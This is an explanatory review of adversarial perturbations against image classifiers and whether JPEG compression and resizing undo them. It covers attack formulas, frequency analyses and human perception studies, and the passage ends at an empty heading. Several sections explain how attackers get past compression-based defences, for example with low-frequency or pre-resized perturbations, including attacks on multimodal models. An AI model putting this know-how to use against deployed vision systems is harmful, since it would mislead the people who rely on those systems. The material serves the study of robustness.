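# Visible and Invisible Adversarial Perturbations and Their Survival Under Image Compression

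## Adversarial images, perturbation size and lossy compression

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a vision model give a wrong output. It may be too faint for people to notice or as visible as a printed sticker. Before an attacker's image reaches a model, a website has usually recompressed it as a JPEG or software has shrunk it to a size the model accepts. These steps alter pixel values and often undo faint attacks by accident. Researchers have disagreed for about a decade over whether this is a reliable defence.

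### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, so an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high holds 150,528 values. Researchers often divide these values by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 8 on the original scale then becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

An image classifier is a function that takes such an array and returns one score per class. ImageNet, the benchmark used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes. The softmax function turns the raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how wrong that answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives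 a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

Training software computes the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each model parameter, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign of each entry then indicates how increasing that value would affect the loss, and the attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss.

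### The discovery

People had been evading spam filters for years before anyone fooled a deep network in a similar way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a label they chose, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found a change that worked and was hard to see for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled a whole set of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images "adversarial examples".

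Two of their comparisons show that this is not ordinary sensitivity to noise. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on the 0-to-1 scale), which left the digits hardly readable. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also transferred: images computed against one model misled another. Examples made for one small network caused a 20.3% error rate on a second network of a different size, while larger random noise caused no errors.

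Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain how small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large effect. Suppose part of a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With 150,528 values and a change of one step in 255, the shift is 590 times the average weight, as much as turning 590 typical values from black to white. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all about equally large, they would typically shift the sum by only one and a half times the average weight.

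Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same accumulation to happen. Theorists are still studying the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example much as the 2013 paper did, as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change.

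### Measuring the size of a change

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures of perturbation size that most studies use. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. L2, the Euclidean measure, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels that differ.

If four pixel values of 100, 150, 200 and 50 become 108, 142, 200 and 54, the differences are 8, −8, 0 and 4. The maximum change is 8, or 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. The Euclidean size is the square root of 64 + 64 + 0 + 16, which is 12, or 12/255. Changing only one of the four values by 12 would give the same Euclidean size but a larger maximum change.

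Most published attacks work under a perturbation budget, also called epsilon or ε, which is the most the attacker may change any value. Papers variously write the same budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. Others report Euclidean size, often divided by the Euclidean size of the image so that pictures of different dimensions are comparable. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses this relative scale. One of its attacks has a budget of 0.03 but a relative size of 0.075, so a reader who confused the two scales would be off by a factor of more than two.

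The two measures also treat concentrated changes very differently. Moving all 150,528 values of an image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean size of about 12.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Turning one 7-by-7-pixel square from black to white gives 12.1. The two changes are nearly equal in Euclidean size, although the first is a faint haze over the whole picture and the second is a small white block. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the measures matches human perception perfectly, and experiments with human viewers give some evidence of how large the mismatch is.

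Some attackers don't try to make their changes faint. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced one region of the image entirely, with no limit on the pixel values inside it and no change outside it. They computed the pattern over many photographs, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that one patch would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. A maximum-change budget is not useful for describing such a patch, since any value may go from 0 to 255. The natural measure of its size is its area. Brown and colleagues dropped the limit because many systems run with no person checking each input, and a person who did see a strange sticker might take it for art.

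### Attacks that spend a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function discards the magnitude of each gradient entry, so nearly every pixel value changes by exactly ε. The attack requires one gradient computation.

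One large step is crude, because the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same procedure with random starting points under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

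xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel value starts at 100 and the budget ε is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. Five upward steps of 2 would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The result must also stay within the valid range of 0 to 255.

Kurakin and colleagues ran these methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, against the Inception v3 classifier. The fast method halved accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget, 2/255, but reduced it little further until 32/255. Accuracy fell almost to zero near 128/255, but people could not recognise the pictures at that level. The extra steps in the iterated methods let them make finer changes and mislead the model more often.

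Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD has since become the standard test of a defence. The conjecture applies only if the attacker can get useful gradients, which some defences prevent.

All these formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss on that label.

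### Attacks that look for the smallest change

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, instead of using a fixed budget for its size.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current image. The border between two classes is then flat, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular. The algorithm steps to the nearest border, recomputes the linear approximation there and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image is across the border. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.19% of the image's Euclidean norm. The fast method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much, to mislead the model on 90% of images.

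Carlini and Wagner turned the search into one minimisation. For a change δ and a wanted label t, their Euclidean attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max( (highest logit among the other classes) − (logit of t), −κ )

The first term penalises the size of the change, and the second penalises failure to get the image classified as t. The second term stops falling once t's score exceeds that of every other class by the margin κ (kappa). To keep the change small, the attack searches for the lowest value of c, the weight on the second term, that still produces a misclassification. Their main experiments set κ to zero, so t only has to score higher than every other class. A higher κ makes the misclassification more confident but the change larger.

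Attacks that stop as soon as the image crosses a decision boundary, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, leave it so close to the boundary that a slight further disturbance may push it back. Carlini and Wagner had a mild version of this problem when they saved their results as ordinary images, which meant rounding each value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding hardly ever spoils an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.1, but their changes were so small that they sometimes had to repair the images afterwards, one pixel value at a time. JPEG compression disturbs an image far more than rounding does, so when a defence undoes nearly every DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner attack, part of the reason may be that the attack stopped so early. Guo and colleagues partly corrected for this by multiplying finished Carlini-Wagner perturbations until they reached a chosen size.

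### What JPEG and resizing do to pixels

JPEG is a lossy format, so the decoded picture differs from the original. The International Telecommunication Union approved the standard, *Recommendation T.81*, on 18 September 1992, and it is still in force.

The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour (chroma) channels. It then usually shrinks the chroma channels, because people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness. The most common setting halves their width and height. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) does this by averaging each 2 by 2 square of values into one, and interpolates between neighbouring values when decoding.

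The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from each value and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to every block:

F(u,v) = ¼ k(u) k(v) Σₓ Σᵧ p(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here p(x,y) is the value at column x and row y, all four indices run from 0 to 7, and k is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 for every other index. The transform converts 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. F(0,0) is proportional to the block's average brightness. Coefficients with higher u and v represent finer stripes and checks, and are small in most photographs.

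Quantisation comes next and causes most of the loss. The encoder divides each coefficient by its entry in a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. In the standard's example table for brightness, the entry for F(0,0) is 16, and some entries for fine patterns are around 100. A coefficient of −415 divided by 16 rounds to −26, which the decoder multiplies back to −416, an error of 1. A fine-pattern coefficient of 30 divided by 100 rounds to 0, and the decoder cannot recover it.

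The quality setting scales the quantization table. *DCT-Shield* (2025) gives the general rule that the scaling factor moves inversely to quality. In practice, "quality 75" usually means the standard's example table scaled by the Independent JPEG Group's rule, which is how *Unified learning-based lossy and lossless JPEG recompression* (2023) uses the term. That rule leaves the table unchanged at 50, roughly halves its entries at 75 and doubles them at 25. Quality is therefore not a percentage, and lowering it from 75 to 50 roughly doubles the rounding steps.

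Lossless coding then packs the rounded numbers into a file. The decoder unpacks them, multiplies them by the quantisation table, inverts the cosine transform, enlarges the chroma channels and converts the result back to red, green and blue. *CNNs for JPEGs* (2023) notes that quantisation and chroma subsampling are the only lossy steps if the software computes the transform precisely enough. The amount of a perturbation that these two steps remove can be calculated.

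Rounding is also a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an attacker who computes gradients directly through JPEG gets no useful information. The colour conversion and the cosine transform don't have this problem because both are matrix multiplications. An attacker can therefore compute useful gradients through all of JPEG by replacing only the rounding with a smooth approximation.

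When software shrinks an image, each new pixel is usually a weighted average of several old ones. If an attacker has changed four neighbouring values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, their unweighted average stays the same, whereas if all four changed by +8, it rises by 8. Some software instead copies one old pixel and discards its neighbours, so any change to the copied pixel survives intact. Cropping an image and then enlarging it also changes the perturbation's position and scale, which Guo and colleagues considered important because attacks depend on where their changes fall.

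### Scoring an attack or a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack causes the intended error. Papers calculate it in slightly different ways. Guo and colleagues, for example, count every image whose predicted label changed, including those the model misclassified before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

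Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to isolate what a transformation such as JPEG does to an attack. Write C(X) = 1 if the model classifies image X correctly and 0 if it does not, A for the attacked version of X, and T for the transformation. Then, summing over all images,

d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(A)] · C(T(A)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(A)]

The denominator is the number of images that the model got right when they were clean and wrong when they were attacked. The numerator is the number of those images that the model gets right again after the transformation.

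Suppose a model classifies 760 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack turns 700 of those into errors. The remaining 60 give a robust accuracy of 6%. If JPEG compression then restores the correct classification for 420 of the 700, the destruction rate is 60%. Robust accuracy with JPEG rises to 48%, provided that the model still classifies the other 60 correctly after compression. The destruction rate doesn't measure the effect on clean images, so a transformation that severely reduces clean accuracy can still have a high destruction rate.

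### What the attacker knows

These numbers mean little without a statement of what the attacker knew about the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access, so typically computes the perturbation on another model and hopes that it transfers to the target.

Attacks also differ in whether they account for the defence. In an unaware attack, the attacker computes a perturbation against the classifier alone, and the defender then compresses the resulting image. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries to defeat the particular defence, for instance by including a smooth version of JPEG in the gradient computation. An attacker with white-box access to the classifier can still be unaware of the compression applied before it.

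Papers often use one label to describe what an attacker knows about both the model and the defence, and the labels conflict. "Gray-box" is the least consistent. For Guo and colleagues, a gray-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters but not the defence. In *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a gray-box attacker knows that the defence is there and can adapt to it by running images through it, but cannot take gradients through it. Räber and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who does not know that the defence exists but may use the classifier's gradients, which is almost exactly what Guo and colleagues call gray-box. An earlier paper from the same group, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), also calls attacks "black-box" when they pass no gradients through the compression.

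Guo and colleagues report in their abstract that their best defence eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks. By their definition, a gray-box attacker does not know that the images will be transformed.

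## Calculations of what compression and resizing remove

An attacker who ignores compression leaves the perturbation's survival to chance. The calculations below use a simplified model to show what the odds of survival depend on. Numbers without a named source are worked examples calculated from the definitions, not experimental results.

### Aligned changes and random changes

The weighted-sum model from Goodfellow and colleagues gives a way to compare an attack with random noise. If wᵢ is the weight of pixel value i and the attacker changes every value by ε in the direction of its weight, the sum, or score, shifts by

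aligned shift = ε · Σ |wᵢ|

With random signs, the shift averages zero and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

random shift = ε · √(Σ wᵢ²)

The square root is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. With n weights of equal size, the aligned shift is √n times the random one, or about 388 times for the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image. The ratio is lower when the weights are unequal, at about 310 if they follow a normal distribution.

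An attacker has fewer pixel values to change in a small image. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 grey pixels has 784 values, so the ratio is at most 28. Even so, when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The fast gradient sign method is exact for such a model, meaning that no other change within the budget does more damage.

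Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise would protect a deeper network. A network trained with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for one trained normally and 17.9% for one trained on attacked images. They argue that random noise has, on average, no component along any given direction, so training almost never includes a harmful change.

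JPEG also adds errors to an image. These errors are unrelated to the classifier's weights, so in this model they act roughly like random signs and would have to be hundreds of times larger than an aligned perturbation to cancel it by chance. If JPEG undoes an attack, it must do so mainly by removing part of the aligned perturbation.

### Why a larger budget helps an attack survive

Let ε₀ be the smallest aligned budget that changes the model's answer on a particular image. A budget of ε then shifts the score by ε/ε₀ times as much as the attacker needs. Suppose that a transformation keeps a fraction r of this shift and does not otherwise move the score. The attack survives if

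r > ε₀ / ε

With ε₀ = 1/255 and a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeds as long as more than an eighth of the shift remains. DeepFool lengthens its perturbation by only 2% after reaching the border between two classes, so it fails if it loses a fiftieth of its effect. The same JPEG setting could therefore undo nearly every DeepFool attack and very few attacks that use a fixed budget of 8/255, even if it removed the same share of both perturbations.

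Some evidence from real networks is consistent with this. Goodfellow and colleagues tracked a network's ten class scores for one image of a 4 while increasing ε along a fixed direction. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. In *SHIELD*, which proposes a JPEG-based defence, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) found that compression recovered less accuracy as the budget of the gradient sign attacks grew.

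The formula overstates what an attacker can do to real networks, which are not linear. With many classes, one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class at once. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered this problem when they penalized the sum of absolute weights in a network's first layer during training. Even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the budget that worked well in adversarial training, was so strong that the network's error on its own training images stayed above 5%.

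The gradient also changes as the perturbation alters the image, so doubling the budget need not double the shift. Iterative attacks account for this, but Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, note that these attacks can overfit the perturbation to one model. Compression also slightly changes the image the model receives, so a very confident mistake on the attacked model is weaker evidence of surplus margin than the linear formula suggests.

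### One JPEG block at quality 75

The fraction r depends on the pattern of the perturbation. For an 8-by-8 block of the brightness channel at quality 75, the standard's example table gives a rounding step of 8 for the coefficient that represents the block's average level and 50 for the highest-frequency coefficient. Rounding can change each coefficient by at most half its step, which is 4 for the first and 25 for the second.

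The cosine transform preserves Euclidean length, so if each of the 64 brightness values randomly rises or falls by 1, independently of the others, each of the 64 coefficients changes by about 1. If the brightness values change by 16 instead, each coefficient changes by about 16.

Suppose the picture was already a JPEG of quality 75. Before the attack, its coefficients lay almost exactly on multiples of their rounding steps, with small errors because the decoder rounds pixels to whole numbers. If a website compresses the attacked picture again with the same rounding steps and block borders, any coefficient that has moved by less than half a step returns to its old value. The table gives the chance that a coefficient moves further than that, assuming the changes are normally distributed.

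| Size of the random signs | Average level (half-step 4) | Highest frequency (half-step 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.01% | practically zero |
| 4 | 32% | practically zero |
| 8 | 62% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 80% | 12% |

The smallest step in the quality-75 quantization table is 5, so a sign perturbation of size 1 rarely shifts any coefficient by more than half its step, and recompression restores nearly all of the original block. At size 16, most blocks' average levels round to a different multiple of their step, while the highest-frequency coefficient still usually returns to its original value.

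Cropping or resizing the picture before the second compression changes this. If someone trims three pixels from the left edge, every block border falls in a new place, and the new coefficients can lie anywhere between two multiples of the step. With a step of 8, a coefficient of 11.5 rounds to 8. If the attacker has added 1, the coefficient becomes 12.5 and rounds to 16, so JPEG turns a change of 1 into a change of 8.

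Most coefficients don't lie so close to a tipping point, but over a whole image the rare large jumps make up for the many changes that disappear. A 224-by-224 image has 784 blocks. Suppose an attacker raises the average-level coefficient by 1 in each block, for instance by brightening eight scattered pixels by one. Recompression with the old borders cancels all 784 changes. With new borders, about one block in eight crosses a tipping point, so 98 blocks jump by 8 each, for a total of 784, the same as before recompression. The perturbation is coarser, but its average effect on a linear score stays the same.

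This compensation works only for coefficients whose values spread over several steps. In most photographs, the fine-pattern coefficients are close to zero wherever the block borders fall. A coefficient of 3 with a step of 50 must grow by 22 before it stops rounding to zero. JPEG therefore removes weak fine patterns whether or not the picture has been cropped, but it reliably removes weak coarse patterns only when the old and new block borders coincide.

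Even when every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down, the pattern affects whether the change survives recompression. Raising all 64 values by 1 raises the average-level coefficient by 8, a full step, so the change survives. A checkerboard of +3 and −3 changes the highest-frequency coefficient by about 20, and if that coefficient started at zero, rounding removes the checkerboard. At +4 and −4, the coefficient reaches 26 and rounds up to 50, making the pattern nearly twice as strong.

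Attackers usually change red, green and blue separately, so compression removes more of the perturbation. Brightness is a weighted average of the three colours. If each colour changes by 1, with its sign chosen independently, brightness changes by only about 0.67. The rest of the perturbation goes into the chroma channels, whose resolution JPEG usually reduces before rounding.

### Averaging when an image shrinks

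When software halves an image's width and height by averaging 2-by-2 squares, a fine checkerboard perturbation cancels out and a smooth one keeps its full strength. If each pixel changes by +ε or −ε independently at random, the average change in a square typically has a magnitude of ε/2.

Shrinking an image more strongly removes more of a perturbation that varies independently from pixel to pixel. If a website reduces a photograph from 1,024 pixels across to 256, and each new value averages 16 old ones, random changes of +8 or −8 fall to a typical size of 2. Whether the attack survives depends on how far the perturbation exceeds the minimum needed to fool the classifier. If the averaging also reduces the shift in the classifier's score to a quarter, a perturbation eight times the minimum is still twice as strong as it needs to be, but one just above the minimum fails.

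A checkerboard made of 2-by-2 squares survives in full if the averaging squares line up with its own. If they are shifted one pixel to the side, each covers two positive and two negative values, which cancel, and the pattern disappears. JPEG commonly averages its chroma channels in the same way, so a fine checkerboard in colour alone can vanish even at the highest quality setting.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

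A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Compression and averaging remove high frequencies most readily, so they would be strong defences if attacks depended on fine patterns. Das and colleagues argued that attacks do, because attackers make no effort to preserve an image's normal mix of frequencies and their perturbations tend to add high ones, which JPEG's quantisation removes. In 2016, Dziugaite and colleagues had suggested a different mechanism, in which JPEG projects attacked images back towards natural ones.

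In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested the claim by running PGD on every test image and splitting the resulting perturbations into frequencies with a Fourier transform. On a normally trained model, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. They are high-frequency only in comparison with natural images, whose strength is concentrated in the low frequencies. Random signs also have an even spectrum, so in terms of frequency they were a fair stand-in for these perturbations in the JPEG example above. On an adversarially trained model, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and resembled natural images.

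In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns of a fixed size to images and found that the normally trained model was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker searching among fairly low frequencies should therefore find errors easily, so Yin and colleagues concluded that JPEG should not be expected to protect against worst-case perturbations. Models can also benefit from using the whole spectrum, because both ends contain information useful for classification. ImageNet models that Yin and colleagues trained only on fine detail, nearly invisible to people, reached over 50% accuracy, and others reached over 30% on images blurred into globs of colour.

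#### Datasets and the sign step

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) raised the strongest objection to a general rule in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They measured how strongly each cosine frequency of a perturbation affected the model's top score. High frequencies mattered most on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide, but low and middle frequencies mattered most on ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet. The result held with a different network architecture. It also held when they shrank the larger images before training, which suggests that image size is not the cause. They think the early success of blurring and JPEG, mostly on CIFAR-10, misled people into treating fine patterns as the essence of an attack.

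In another test, they trained models while randomly deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. An attacker has good reason to change an image's coarse content when a model depends on it so heavily. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) supports the TinyImageNet result but found CIFAR-10 models sensitive to both low and high frequencies, so how this sensitivity varies by dataset is not settled.

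Maiya and colleagues also point out that the sign step in common attacks leaks low-frequency information into high frequencies. For example, if the gradient is a sine wave, taking its sign produces a square wave, which has 81% of its energy at the original frequency and 19% at three times, five times and higher odd multiples of that frequency. Compression can remove much of that 19% without affecting the component at the original frequency.

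#### Recent measurements

Newer work on ImageNet seems at first to contradict Maiya and colleagues. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the power of finished perturbations was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the highest. The pattern was similar at budgets of 3/255, 4/255 and 5/255, for one-step attacks, and for attacks with a Euclidean limit.

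The counting method explains at least some of the rise. It adds up the power of all waves with the same frequency, whatever their orientation, and there are many more waves at high frequencies than at low ones. The band from 56 to 112 cycles per image contains about four times as many as the band from 28 to 56, so even a flat spectrum would rise on the graph. The sign step may also contribute, but it can't explain the whole rise, since the Euclidean attacks normally don't use one.

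Shao and colleagues then tested whether reliance on high frequencies causes the vulnerability. Among networks trained to match recordings from human brains, those that relied less on the highest band were more robust. But when the researchers made ordinary networks rely more on low frequencies, robustness improved only modestly, even though the shift was much larger than in the brain-matched networks. Relying on low frequencies therefore seems to accompany robustness more than cause it.

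Two papers on purification, which rebuilds an image with a learned model, appear to support the high-frequency view. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that perturbations barely change the strength of low-frequency waves. *MANI-Pure* (2025) agrees but adds that they disturb the phase, or position, of the waves at all frequencies. A perturbation spread evenly across frequencies could also barely change low-frequency strength, because the low-frequency waves in photographs are already strong. Adding 8 to a coefficient of 800 changes it by 1%, while adding 8 to a coefficient of 4 triples it.

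Filtering experiments avoid this difficulty because they measure which frequencies make the attack work. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and passed them through filters that let in more and more high frequencies. The accuracy of convolutional networks, the older standard design, rose to only about 40%, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation came through. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did worse because low and middle frequencies already carried much of the attack, so a filter tuned to protect one design may do little for the other.

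Two 2026 studies of models that combine images with text differ more sharply. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, drifted towards middle and high frequencies. Perturbations confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency ones at 2/255. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) restricted PGD similarly on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. At 8/255, success rates were 79.00% for low frequencies, 82.25% for high frequencies and 81.25% with no restriction. With 400 test samples, each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so these differences are too small to rank the bands.

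The two studies may disagree partly because a budget of 8/255 is larger than the attacks need. If a small fraction of that budget is enough to change a model's answer, perturbations in efficient and inefficient frequency bands will both succeed at the full budget, and only tests at smaller budgets would show the difference. This is a guess, because the studies also used different models and different measures of damage.

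#### What an attacker can choose

Most of these spectra describe attacks that weren't designed with frequency in mind. Yin and colleagues warned that the statistics depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation, and later attacks support this. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed code inside an image generator. After decoding, the perturbations concentrate near the lowest frequencies, whereas those computed directly on pixels extend much higher. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) divided the spectrum more finely and found significant perturbations in the upper parts of the low bands. A black-box attack that combined those parts with the low bands succeeded 99% of the time on average.

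Sharma and colleagues limited an iterated attack on images 299 pixels wide to the lowest 128 by 128 cosine frequencies, about 18% of the total, and compared it with attacks limited to equally large sets of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The targets included the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which cleaned or transformed each image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Low-frequency attacks beat the other restricted attacks throughout, and they clearly beat the unrestricted attack against the defended models. The competition's winning defence, a learned denoiser, gave no more protection than the classifier behind it gave alone.

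Against an ordinary classifier with no defence, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one, which could exploit weaknesses at every frequency. Limiting the attack to the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies also cut its success against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 54.6% to 37.0%. Low frequencies are therefore not inherently better for attacks; they helped on ImageNet because the defences had left them unprotected. Shrinking the perturbation and enlarging it again, instead of filtering it, gave similar results, so an attacker can get past such defences with a perturbation that has already been resized.

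Low-frequency perturbations are easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found theirs noticeable at a perturbation limit of 16/255, where they considered unrestricted perturbations imperceptible. Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, looked for the best compromise between attack success and visibility by changing JPEG coefficients directly and dividing the success rate by an estimate of how large the change looks to people. Changing middle frequencies often gave the best ratio, most clearly when the defender used JPEG compression.

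## Experiments on what people can see

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible because its size limit is small, without testing whether people can see it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with pixel norms, such as maximum change or Euclidean size. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on attacks with no pixel limit. Many of these papers never assessed image quality, and others relied on automatic scores.

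"Invisible" can also mean several things: that a person who compares the attacked image with the original sees no difference, that someone who sees only the attacked image and has no reason for suspicion notices nothing odd, or that the perturbation doesn't change what people think the image shows. These don't always go together, since people can easily see some perturbations that don't change their judgement.

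### Detecting a change

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed online workers an ImageNet photograph and an attacked version in random order, for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second. They then asked whether the two images were the same or different. Workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three budgets each. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

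*IAP* (2025) proposes an adversarial patch that is faint instead of conspicuous. In its test, 28 people with a background in machine learning each looked at 20 pairs of images, with one clean and one attacked image in each pair. They picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of the pairs with the faint patch and 94.5% of the pairs with an ordinary one. But they could also answer that both images looked clean, so anyone with only a slight suspicion could avoid choosing. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have scored 50%, and any score reliably above that would have shown that they could detect the patch at least weakly.

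In other studies, people see one image at a time and say whether they think someone has altered it. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) did this in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. People almost always missed the faintest changes and caught larger ones at a "semi-consistent rate". The paper gives the larger budget as 4.8, which probably means 4 and 8.

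*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) used 50 images, half of them attacked. Participants flagged 42% of the attacked images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also wrongly flagged more clean images at 8/255, so the second figure is hard to interpret. Flagging 27% of clean images too would mean they were guessing, while flagging only 2% would mean they could see the change in about a quarter of the attacked images.

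The same paper shows how much visibility can vary at one budget. Ten participants each looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers falsely told them that half the images were clean and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks but don't give detection rates. Sharma and colleagues had considered ordinary perturbations imperceptible at this budget, which is evidently not a safe assumption for every attack.

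Fazlija and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies, on six attacks that recolour an image or rebuild it with a generative model. Their 346 participants passed a colour-vision test and had to spot the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), in a session that took about 20 minutes overall. An attack counted as imperceptible only if there was statistical evidence that its average rating was within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. The researchers required this evidence because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference.

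All six attacks failed by a wide margin. The least visible, AdvPP, averaged a rating of −0.52 against 0.59 for the real photographs, and the most visible, NCF, averaged −1.69 against 1.03. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success is unrelated to its visibility, but six attacks are too few to settle the question, and there is some reason to doubt this conclusion. AdvPP fooled the classifier on only 8% of images and NCF on 92%, and the attack with the second-lowest success rate also had the second-best rating.

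One of the six, a recolouring attack named cAdv, had passed an earlier test. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw attacked and original images side by side for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the cAdv version 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the later study by Fazlija and colleagues, cAdv images averaged −1.67. That study attacked an adversarially trained classifier, which may have forced cAdv to make larger changes. Its participants also had practice and more time. They answered a different question too, and a car in the wrong colour can still look realistic.

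### Noticing a change unprompted

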